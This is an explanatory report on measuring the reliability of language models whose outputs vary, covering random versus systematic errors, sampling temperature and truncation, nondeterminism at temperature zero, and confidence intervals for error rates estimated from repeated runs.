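# Measuring the Reliability of AI Systems Whose Outputs Vary: Error Bounds, Resampling and Temperature

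## Errors in a system that answers differently each time

A large language model is a computer program that continues a given piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and so do "agents", which carry out multi-step tasks by calling other software. Such a system may give different answers to the same question, and sometimes one is right and another wrong, so testing a question once shows little about how reliably the system answers it. To measure reliability, an engineer has to define what counts as an error and estimate how often the system makes one and on which questions. The engineer also needs to know whether an error occurs on every attempt or only some, because that largely determines whether asking again can help.

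### How one question gets many answers

A model produces an answer one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers who use these models, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Barolo's example, after the phrase "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a special end marker or the text reaches its maximum length.

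Chance enters when a token is picked. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats a language model as a probability distribution paired with a sampling function, which takes the distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. The tokens can be pictured end to end along a line of length one, each taking up as much room as its probability, with the function returning the token where the random number lands. With Barolo's figures in the order above, 0.05 lands on "participants" and 0.10 on "women". Nothing else in this scheme is random, so the same text and the same random numbers give the same answer. A setting called temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. The software can skip the draw and always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

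The model computes each new distribution from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn, so a small early difference can grow. A run that drew "women" goes on to finish a sentence about women. In a worked arithmetic problem, a wrong digit in the second line becomes part of the input for every line below it.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) gives the example of "umbrella", a word of two tokens, whose probability is the probability of "um" times the probability of "brella" given "um". If those were 0.5 and 0.9 (invented figures), "umbrella" would come up 45% of the time. The probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of such factors, so any one exact wording is very improbable, even when nearly every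 likely wording gives the same correct result. Reliability therefore depends on the total probability of all the wordings that amount to the same answer. Adding this up over every possible text is impossible, so the practical method is to draw samples and group them, which estimates the distribution of answers to a question, some of them correct. In one of its experiments, *Distributional Alignment* does this with 100 sampled words per question, clustered by meaning.

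### What an error rate averages over

A *run* is one complete attempt by the system at one question or task. Anthropic calls this a "trial" and runs several per task because the outputs vary. The *grader*, which software engineers call an oracle, is the procedure that determines whether the answer from each run was correct. It may be a comparison with a reference answer, a set of software tests, a human reviewer or a second model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a failure from the judgement that a failure occurred, since a grader can miss real failures and can mark down acceptable work. Anthropic describes an example of the second error, in which a system failed a test as written although it had found a better solution for the user.

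The *per-question success probability*, p_i, is the share of runs that would be correct if the system attempted question i indefinitely. Evaluators can only estimate p_i from a finite number of runs. Seven correct runs out of ten suggest a value near 0.7, but a question with a p_i of 0.5 would give seven or more correct out of ten about one time in six.

The *error rate* is the probability that one run, on a question drawn from a stated population, is wrong. If question i makes up a share w_i of that population, then

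error rate = sum over all questions of w_i × (1 − p_i).

If every question has equal weight, this is one minus the average of the p_i. The formula averages first over the runs of each question, which gives p_i, and then over the questions. Any test covers only some of the questions and a few runs of each, so its result is an estimate, and statisticians attach a confidence interval to it.

In software engineering, the weights w_i come from the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in actual use (as defined by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025, in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*). Zhao's definition adds the operating conditions. A set of test questions has weights too, usually equal ones, which may not match anyone's actual use. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems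 of Assessing Software Reliability*, had already called it a truism that the reliability of the same operating system can differ greatly from one site to another.

The criterion of failure can change the error rate just as much. Suppose that in 100 runs a system answers correctly 90 times, answers wrongly 5 times and declines to answer 5 times. Its error rate is 5% if declining is acceptable and 10% if it is not. An error rate has no definite meaning unless its population of inputs and criterion of failure are stated. The rates given below for two imaginary systems hold only if the population and the grader stay fixed.

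### Two systems with the same score

System A always answers the same 90% of questions correctly (p_i = 1) and always gets the other 10% wrong (p_i = 0). System B has a p_i of 0.9 on every question, so it gets any given question wrong one time in ten. Both have an error rate of 10% and score about 90% on a large test.

System B makes *random errors*, which appear on some runs of a question but not others. System A makes *systematic errors*, which recur on all or most runs of the same question. An evaluator who runs each question once can't tell the systems apart, because each gets about ten answers in a hundred wrong. A second run shows the difference, because System A fails all the same questions again, while System B fails only about a tenth of the questions it failed the first time. The table shows the expected results for 100 questions with ten independent runs each, assuming that ten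 of the questions belong to the tenth that System A fails.

| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs out of 1,000 | 100 | about 100 |
| Questions with no wrong run | 90 | about 35 |
| Questions with exactly one wrong run | 0 | about 39 |
| Questions with two to nine wrong runs | 0 | about 26 |
| Questions wrong on all ten runs | 10 | almost certainly 0 |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) begins its case against relying on average accuracy with this distinction. If an agent fails on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, its operator can give those tasks to people and the rest to the agent, which isn't possible if the agent fails unpredictably at the same rate. In the example, suppose a person who makes no mistakes takes over a tenth of the questions. With System A, the operator can give the person the tenth that the system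 gets wrong, and the combined error rate falls from 10% to zero. With System B, the combined rate falls only to 9%, whichever tenth the person takes.

System A is easier to work with than System B only if somebody can identify the kind of question it gets wrong. If it fails on every question about one country's tax law, a simple filter can send those questions to an accountant. If the failing questions look like all the others, the operator can find them only by checking answers, and the resulting list doesn't help with new questions. Until somebody finds the pattern, a user who asks either system ten new questions, drawn independently from the same population, has the same 35% chance of seeing no errors.

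System A's error rate also depends on which questions a user asks. A user who never asks the tenth of questions that it gets wrong sees no errors, while a user who draws half of their questions from that tenth sees an error half the time. System B's error rate is 10% for both users. An error rate measured on one group of users therefore applies more reliably to another when the errors are random, but a test score alone does not show whether they are.

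Real systems show both patterns. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly under greedy decoding and drew 15 more answers to each. They labelled an error "self-consistent" if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer, and "inconsistent" otherwise. They tested versions of Qwen and Llama with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and general-knowledge questions, and every model made both kinds of error. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. The finding that both kinds occur is safer than this trend, which may not hold for current systems because the models tested are small and by now old, and short factual questions are a narrow test.

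Fifteen identical wrong answers do not prove that p_i is zero. If the model gives that wrong answer on 95% of runs, all 15 samples will still give it about 46% of the time. A systematic error can also produce different wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues mention a chatbot that New York City's government launched in 2024 to advise businesses. Ten journalists asked it the same question and received answers that varied in wording and content but were all wrong, so a count of correct runs would have been zero out of ten. Tan and colleagues would call this error "inconsistent", but by the definition used here it is systematic because the answers are wrong each time.

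### Why a program without chance still needs probabilities

An ordinary program with a bug behaves like System A, and engineers used probability to describe the reliability of such programs long before language models existed. The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability that software operates without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. A deterministic program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until somebody repairs the fault. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) explains that its failures are still unpredictable, because the assessor does not know which inputs trigger faults or which inputs will come next. A language model that samples its tokens adds a third uncertainty, because the assessor can know an input, have seen the system fail on it, and still not know whether it will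 fail again. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adopt the Institute's definition but replace the period of time with a number of future tasks, each begun in a fresh session. They exclude agents that keep a memory between tasks, since one outcome can then influence the next.

Reliability engineers use "random" and "systematic" differently from this report. They usually apply "random" to hardware that wears out or breaks, and "systematic" to design faults. Littlewood and Strigini find this usage somewhat misleading, because "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, not when failures will occur. For language models, the useful test is whether the error recurs when the same question is run again, whatever its cause.

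### Structural gaps

Drawing more samples cannot address some causes of systematic errors. In this report, we call these causes "structural gaps", which is not a standard term. A structural gap is a fixed deficiency in the system, its input, its verifier or its tests that makes some errors persist, or keeps them hidden, no matter how many samples we draw.

A system may give wrong answers because it lacks the necessary knowledge. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but Barolo notes that its training data ended on 30 September 2024. Without a search tool, GPT-5 would not produce the text of a law passed between those dates, even in a thousand runs, except by a lucky guess.

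A gap in the input is missing information that the system needs. A customer-support model that has to explain a bill without seeing the customer's tariff can only guess the tariff, and a better model would have the same problem.

A *verifier* is a check that accepts or rejects answers while the system is in use, such as a set of tests that a generated program must pass. If none of the tests includes an empty list, they will not catch a program that crashes only on empty lists, no matter how many samples are drawn. The operator may therefore keep sampling until a program passes and still end up with a broken one.

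A gap in the tests hides errors but does not cause them. For example, an evaluation may contain no questions in Portuguese although a fifth of the users write in it, or its grader may use a wrong reference answer. Running the same questions more times then makes the measured error rate more precise but no closer to the rate that users experience. Even though System B's errors are purely random, the evaluation would report an error rate of 5% instead of 10% if its grader accepted half of the wrong answers, and further runs would not correct this.

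## Temperature and the other sources of variation

Temperature is the main setting an operator can use to change how often a language model gives each of its possible answers without altering the model. The arithmetic of the computers that run the model also causes the answers to vary, even when the temperature is zero.

### From raw scores to probabilities

At each step, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides these scores by the temperature T and converts them into probabilities with the softmax formula. If token k has the raw score l_k, then

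probability of token k = exp(l_k / T) ÷ (sum over all tokens i of exp(l_i / T)),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores double before exponentiation at T = 0.5 and halve at T = 2.

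| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

At a given temperature, the relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their scores. A token one point ahead of another is 2.7 times as likely at T = 1, 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5 and 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. As T approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit and the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software uses greedy decoding at that setting.

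High temperatures do more harm in a real vocabulary than in this small one. Suppose that one suitable token has a score of 20 and 100,000 unsuitable tokens each have a score of 0. The chance of drawing an unsuitable token is then about 0.02% at T = 1 but 82% at T = 2. The total is high at T = 2 because there are so many unsuitable tokens, even though each one is still very unlikely.

Operators therefore often combine temperature with truncation, which removes the least likely tokens before sampling and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. In the three-token example, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first two tokens at T = 1 and rescales their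 probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. At T = 2 the first two probabilities add up to only 0.81, so top-p keeps the third token as well.

Truncation thus becomes looser as the temperature rises, if the software applies the temperature first. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) reports an extreme case, using Llama 3 70B on a set of algebra questions. With top-p sampling, accuracy fell from 74% at T = 1 to zero at T = 10. With min-k, a method that separates the cut-off from the temperature, accuracy at T = 10 was still 73.6%. Hardly anyone would run a model at T = 10, but the result suggests that most of the damage at very high temperatures comes from the long tail of unsuitable tokens. Truncation can also do harm, because if every route to the right answer needs a token below the cut-off, no number of samples will produce that answer.

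### Why greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer

Temperature never changes how the possible next tokens rank by probability, so the token with the highest score stays the most probable at every setting. It can change how whole answers rank, because the software applies the temperature to each token choice separately and an answer combines several choices.

Suppose that at T = 1 the first token of an answer is X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4. Y always leads to the right answer, while X leads to one wrong answer 55% of the time and to another 45% of the time. The right answer then has probability 0.40, and the two wrong answers have probabilities 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 and 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. Greedy decoding never produces the right answer, even though it is the most probable of the three, because it picks X, the more probable first token, and then the more probable of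 the two wrong answers.

| Temperature | Right answer (through Y) | First wrong answer (through X) | Second wrong answer (through X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The right answer is the most probable one only above a temperature of about 0.72, so majority voting over many runs would find it at T = 1 but not at T = 0.5.

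Real questions behave like this too. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how the per-question success probability changes with temperature. It tested four models with up to about 20 billion parameters on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. The success probability either starts at 1 at temperature zero and falls as the temperature rises, or starts at 0, climbs to a single peak and then falls. Some questions of the second kind peak at temperatures very close to zero, so slight randomness is enough to move the model off its wrong greedy answer. Most of these questions are otherwise easy.

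If the computer repeats its arithmetic exactly, every question has a p_i of either 0 or 1 at temperature zero. Greedy decoding therefore turns any system into one like System A, whose errors recur on the same questions. The effect of greedy decoding on the error rate is harder to predict and can be found only by testing at temperature zero. System B, for example, fails one time in ten on every question when it samples. Its error rate would drop from 10% to zero if greedy decoding led to the right answer on every question, but would double to 20% if greedy decoding led to a wrong answer on a fifth of them.

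### Effects on accuracy

User guides commonly recommend a low temperature for factual work and a higher one for creative work. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, objected that such guides rarely cite evidence, and tested the advice. They gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 100 multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to medicine. Each model answered every question ten times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1.0. None showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and neither did GPT-3.5 on a longer exam of 1,000 questions (p = 0.40). They also tested GPT-3.5 at temperatures above 1.0 on the 100-question exam. Its text quickly lost coherence, and its accuracy reached zero at about 1.6.

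This is weaker evidence for "no effect" than it may sound. A hundred questions are too few to reveal a difference of two or three points. The statistical test also treated the answers at each temperature as if they came from separate sets of questions, so the large differences in difficulty between questions could easily hide a small effect. When Renze and Guven divided the long exam by subject, two of the ten parts did show significant differences. They traced these to temperature zero, where GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right on all ten attempts or on none. Success rates on individual questions changed a good deal between temperatures while the average stayed about the same, so temperature affected which questions the model got wrong more than it affected the total number of errors.

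*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared each question with itself at T = 0 and T = 1, which is a better design for detecting small differences. It tested four recent open models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts. The share of questions on which a model recalled everything required differed by less than half a percentage point between the two settings, and no difference was significant. *GYROval* (2026) likewise found no significant difference between T = 0 and the vendors' recommended settings in any of eleven models, though it measured which cultural values the answers favoured, not whether they were correct.

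One result seems to contradict these. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that factual accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose in every model it tested, and that small models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases. But it used only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so accuracy could only fall. Under this procedure, System B would show a drop from 100% to 90% even if the temperature stayed the same. The selection doesn't explain why the losses grew as the temperature rose, which is probably a real effect. But it excluded any question that the model had first answered incorrectly and would have answered correctly at a higher temperature.

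There is less evidence on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49, 50, 50 and 46 correct answers out of 156 at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The one-answer lead at 0.4 and 0.7 is too small to support the paper's conclusion that moderate temperatures have an advantage.

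Long inputs and outputs can also lead to endless repetition. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), who works for the AI software company Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open models on questions about collections of documents at four temperatures, with eight runs per configuration. He generated the documents from a database of invented facts so that a program could grade every answer without human or model judges. With long inputs, some models fell into loops and wrote until they hit the length limit, far more often at temperature zero. Given 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B looped on 14% of responses at T = 0, 11% at 0.4, 6% at 0.7 and 2% at 1.0. With 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 looped on 2.6% at T = 0 and 0.05% at T = 1.0. Roig's explanation is that greedy decoding cannot escape a loop once repetition becomes the most probable continuation, whereas a random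 draw eventually breaks it.

Looping also explains some of the accuracy that heavily compressed models lose under greedy decoding. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B that stores its weights, the numbers learned in training, in about 2 bits each. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and reduced looping. Qwen3-8B, compressed the same way, scored 16–17% at both temperatures, and nearly all of its outputs looped or ran out of space.

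Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 (60%) of Roig's 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware. On questions about things that the documents never mention, temperature zero gave the fewest invented answers in 47% of combinations, and one of the three higher temperatures did so in the other 48 (53%). Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase invention for the majority of models, but he compares one setting with the best of three. If temperature made no difference, zero would come first in only about a quarter of the combinations. His data therefore fit a modest advantage for temperature zero on both measures, alongside a serious risk of loops when the input is long. The differences were mostly small. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about two points.

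Users of many reasoning models can no longer choose the temperature. According to a table that a user posted in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when reasoning is off. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. A program that requests temperature zero from that model will get answers at whatever setting Anthropic has chosen.

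### How the number of samples changes the best temperature

The experiments above mostly score one answer at a time. An operator who can draw many answers and recognise a right one may do best at a different temperature. Suppose a test has one easy question and one hard one. At a low temperature, the model gets the easy question right on 90% of runs and the hard one on 0.01%. At a higher temperature, the figures are 80% and 1%. With one run per question, the low temperature has the higher expected score, 45% against 40.5%. With 100 runs per question, the model will almost certainly solve the easy question at least once at either temperature, but its chance of solving the hard one at least once is 1% at the low temperature and 63% at the higher one.

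Orly and colleagues formalize this by defining the hardness of a question as H = −1 / ln(1 − P), where P is its success probability on one run and ln is the natural logarithm. H is the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of at least one success, so the hard question above has a hardness of about 100 at the higher temperature. An additional attempt brings the largest gain on questions whose hardness equals the number of attempts, K. Much easier questions are already solved and much harder ones remain unsolved, so neither group much affects which temperature is best. By their calculation, the gain stays above 37% of its maximum only for questions with a hardness between about a third of K and six times K. Changing K therefore changes which questions matter most, and success rates on those questions may peak at a different temperature.

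Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found the same pattern in four small Qwen3 models. They drew 1,024 samples per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, and one sample at zero. For one model they examined in detail, average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, as Renze and Guven had found, but the chance that at least one of 1,024 samples was right (pass@k) differed noticeably. The average depends mostly on easy questions, which the model solves at any temperature. Pooling the samples from all temperatures raised the share of questions solved by 7.3 percentage points, averaged over five sets, compared with 1,024 samples at T = 0.6 alone.

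The pooled result used about twelve times as many samples, which would normally be enough to explain a gain. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 samples at a single temperature on a 2025 mathematics competition, the AIME, and found no further questions that the model solved by valid reasoning. But the competition has only 30 problems, and pooling added just two of them in this comparison. They also argue that some hard questions are solvable at one temperature and not at another, citing a problem that the model solved twice in 1,024 runs at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. This example is weak evidence, because a model with a true success rate of two in 1,024 at both temperatures would still score zero in 1,024 runs about 14% of the time.

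Orly and colleagues found that the best possible mix of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K, but its lead was small when they chose the single temperature to suit K. The drawback of mixing is that samples drawn at a temperature that suits one question are largely wasted on another. In their simplest model, with two questions whose success probabilities peak at different temperatures, splitting the samples helps only if a compromise temperature gives each question less than half of its best success probability. They found such widely separated peaks to be uncommon.

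The best temperature also depends on how the operator selects the final answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that a reliable check can pick out a right answer even if it appears rarely, while voting over many samples succeeds only if the right answer is the most probable one. Raising the temperature helps voting when it makes the right answer the most probable, as it does in the example with X and Y between T = 0.5 and T = 1, and may hurt it otherwise. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that the best temperature range for voting varied with the number of samples and the model. Models whose training data resembled the task tended to do better at higher temperatures.

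### Why answers differ at temperature zero

The same question often gets different answers even under greedy decoding, which makes no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the differences to the way computers add numbers.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three digits of precision, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In one of the post's demonstrations, eight numbers whose exact sum is zero gave 102 different totals when a program added them in 10,000 random orders. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step, and a graphics processor divides this work among many small processing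 units, or cores.

Thinking Machines Lab rejects many engineers' assumption that the order of additions varies because the cores finish at unpredictable times. The lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. Some operations depend on which core finishes first, but computing the next token normally involves none of them.

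The order of addition changes because the batch size changes. For speed, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core has enough work to compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up their results. This changes the order of addition, which may change the final digits. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user cannot see or control. The server would return the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user who repeats only their own request may get a different answer.

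A change in the final digits usually has no consequence because the leading token is well ahead, but it matters when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run assigned 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have", while another run of the same question assigned 46.64% to "know" and 46.65% to "have". Greedy decoding chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and from then on the two runs could diverge completely.

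Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city, and the experiment did not measure whether later differences affected accuracy.

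The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. For one of the main operations, this means cutting long sums into pieces of a fixed length instead of into a number of pieces that depends on the current load. With this "batch-invariant" software, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the software is slower. A test of 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with a first version of the new software and 42 after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this work.

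Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores by running four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, covering two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of the accuracy, in percentage points, over the twelve set-ups. AIME'24 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and MATH500 has 500. BF16 is a common 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits, and FP32 is a 32-bit format with about seven.

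| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest figure, 9.15 points, amounts to fewer than three problems out of 30. On the larger test, the same model varied by about one point. The reasoning models were less stable, probably because they write far more tokens, so there are more near-ties and more later text for a change to affect. More precise arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation. Yuan and colleagues recommend it to anyone who reports a single greedy run, and otherwise advise several runs at a temperature above zero. Their software saves memory by storing the model's weights in 16 bits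 and converting them to 32 bits for the calculation.

Studies that repeated their tests at temperature zero on commercial services mostly found that scores varied little. *MemCode* (2026) ran a memory system built on GPT-4o-mini six times on 1,540 questions, and its scores stayed within 0.84 points, or 13 questions. In *MEME* (2026), which repeated its trials five times, the standard deviation of overall accuracy was at most two points for each system. However, one system that made several model calls in a row for each question had a standard deviation of 15 points on one kind of task. Overall scores can also vary less than the individual answers do, because a question that goes from right to wrong offsets one that goes from wrong to right.

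### Whether deterministic decoding makes a system more reliable

Renze and Guven recommend temperature zero for problem-solving because it makes results easier to reproduce and, in their measurements, did not reduce accuracy. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, defends the setting in similar terms. It acknowledges that outputs still vary somewhat, but argues that this variation affects only the few items on which two options are nearly tied, whereas sampling can change an answer wherever the model is less than certain. This argument is reasonable for short outputs but less convincing for long reasoning, where Yuan and colleagues often found very small gaps between the two leading tokens.

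In *Stochastic CHAOS*, a direct reply to Thinking Machines Lab, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against deterministic output. They say that a language model represents a whole distribution of answers, and that reducing it to one fixed output hides the information testers most need. A question that the model would get right on 55% of sampled runs can then look the same as one it would get right on all of them. They also report that models which seem perfectly reliable on standard prompts often fail when a tester rephrases or reorders the prompt, and that rare harmful outputs appear only when the tester draws many samples from varied prompts. A prompt that defeats a deterministic system's safeguards will also work every time an attacker uses it.

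Not all of this counts against determinism itself. A tester can also rephrase prompts at temperature zero, and would find the same kind of fragility. Rare sampled outputs are a real danger if users receive sampled answers, but if the operator always uses greedy decoding, a test at T = 1 measures a different system from the one people use. Joshi and colleagues accept that identical outputs are very valuable for debugging, for checking that an update has broken nothing, and for some audits.

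The two sides are also partly talking about different things. Batch-invariant software removes the accidental variation that comes from server load, and it does not require temperature zero. An operator can sample at T = 1, record the random numbers and later replay any run exactly. Joshi and colleagues similarly distinguish intended randomness from numerical accidents, and want developers to aim for a stable distribution of answers, with stable meaning, instead of identical text. Batch-invariant software is slower, which is a practical objection to it, but testers who use it can still measure the spread of answers.

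The claim that greedy decoding itself improves reliability is harder to defend, because it confuses repeatability with accuracy. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) notes that a lower temperature reduces variation between runs but cannot prevent errors caused by missing, outdated or wrong knowledge. When a model answers a question correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others, greedy decoding makes it either consistently right or consistently wrong on that question. The measurements above suggest that these gains and losses nearly balance on average.

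Sampling and greedy decoding can still affect users very differently. If 1,000 people ask the same question and sampling gives the right answer 90% of the time, about 100 of them get a wrong answer, and any of those who ask again will probably get the right one. With exactly repeatable greedy decoding, either nobody gets a wrong answer or all 1,000 get the same wrong answer, and asking again changes nothing. An operator who checks answers in advance and corrects the faulty ones may prefer greedy decoding, because one check covers everyone who asks in the same words. If nobody checks, disagreement between sampled answers may be the only sign of an error, and greedy decoding removes it.

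## Estimating an error rate from questions and repeated runs

Suppose an evaluator draws n questions at random from a population, runs a system K times on each, and reports the share of correct runs as the score. Different questions, or new runs on the same ones, would have given a somewhat different score. The *standard error* is the standard deviation the score would have over many repetitions of the whole test, each with new questions and new runs. The error rate has the same standard error as the score.

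*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gave the first full account of how to calculate error bars for language models, using methods that survey researchers and social scientists had developed long before.

### Variation between questions and between runs

The share of correct answers among K runs of question i varies around p_i with variance p_i(1 − p_i)/K, like the share of heads in K tosses of a biased coin. The p_i also differ from one question to the next. These two kinds of variation are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and averaging over n independently drawn questions divides the sum by n:

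variance of the score = V_between / n + V_within / (nK).

V_between is the variance of p_i across the population of questions, and V_within is the average of p_i(1 − p_i). The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Adding questions shrinks both terms, but adding runs per question increases K, which shrinks only the V_within term.

For System A, V_between is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and V_within is zero. For System B, the two values are swapped. The table gives both systems' standard errors, in percentage points, on a test of 100 questions.

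| Runs per question | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The two systems match at one run per question because V_between and V_within always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average success probability. With a single run on each of n questions, the standard error for any system is the square root of m(1 − m)/n. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so ten errors in 100 questions give an interval from 4.1% to 15.9% for the error rate. If evaluators built intervals this way on many tests, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

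These estimates assume that the questions represent a larger population. Most evaluations are meant to measure how a system would perform on new questions, but if the evaluator cares only about the 100 questions themselves, V_between drops out. System A's standard error is then zero, because one run reveals its exact score. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls accuracy on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on similar questions "generalized accuracy". *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a driving test with a published list of questions as a case where only the fixed set matters.

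For that purpose, Miller recommends averaging the K runs of each question, taking the standard deviation of the n averages and dividing it by the square root of n. The result includes both kinds of variation. Evaluators sometimes pool all nK runs as if they were independent. For System A with ten runs per question, this gives 0.95 points instead of 3. Others run the whole test several times and report how much the total varies. System A would get the same total every time, so its error bar would be zero. Wang criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench, a test for agents, for basing their confidence intervals only on this variation between runs.

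Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make the runs agree more. In his example, the success probabilities on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. Greedy decoding turns every p_i above 0.5 into 1 and the rest into 0. V_within falls to 0, but V_between triples to 1/4. With 100 questions and many runs, the evaluator could reduce the standard error to 2.9 points at the original temperature, but it stays at 5 at temperature zero.

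### How much repeated runs add

The benefit of repeated runs depends on the *intraclass correlation*, ρ = V_between / (V_between + V_within). It is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same question. Substituting it into the variance formula shows that nK runs are as informative as single runs on

effective sample size = nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent questions. System A has a ρ of 1, so its effective sample size is n however often the evaluator repeats the test. System B has a ρ of 0 and an effective sample size of nK. For anything in between, the effective sample size approaches n/ρ as K grows.

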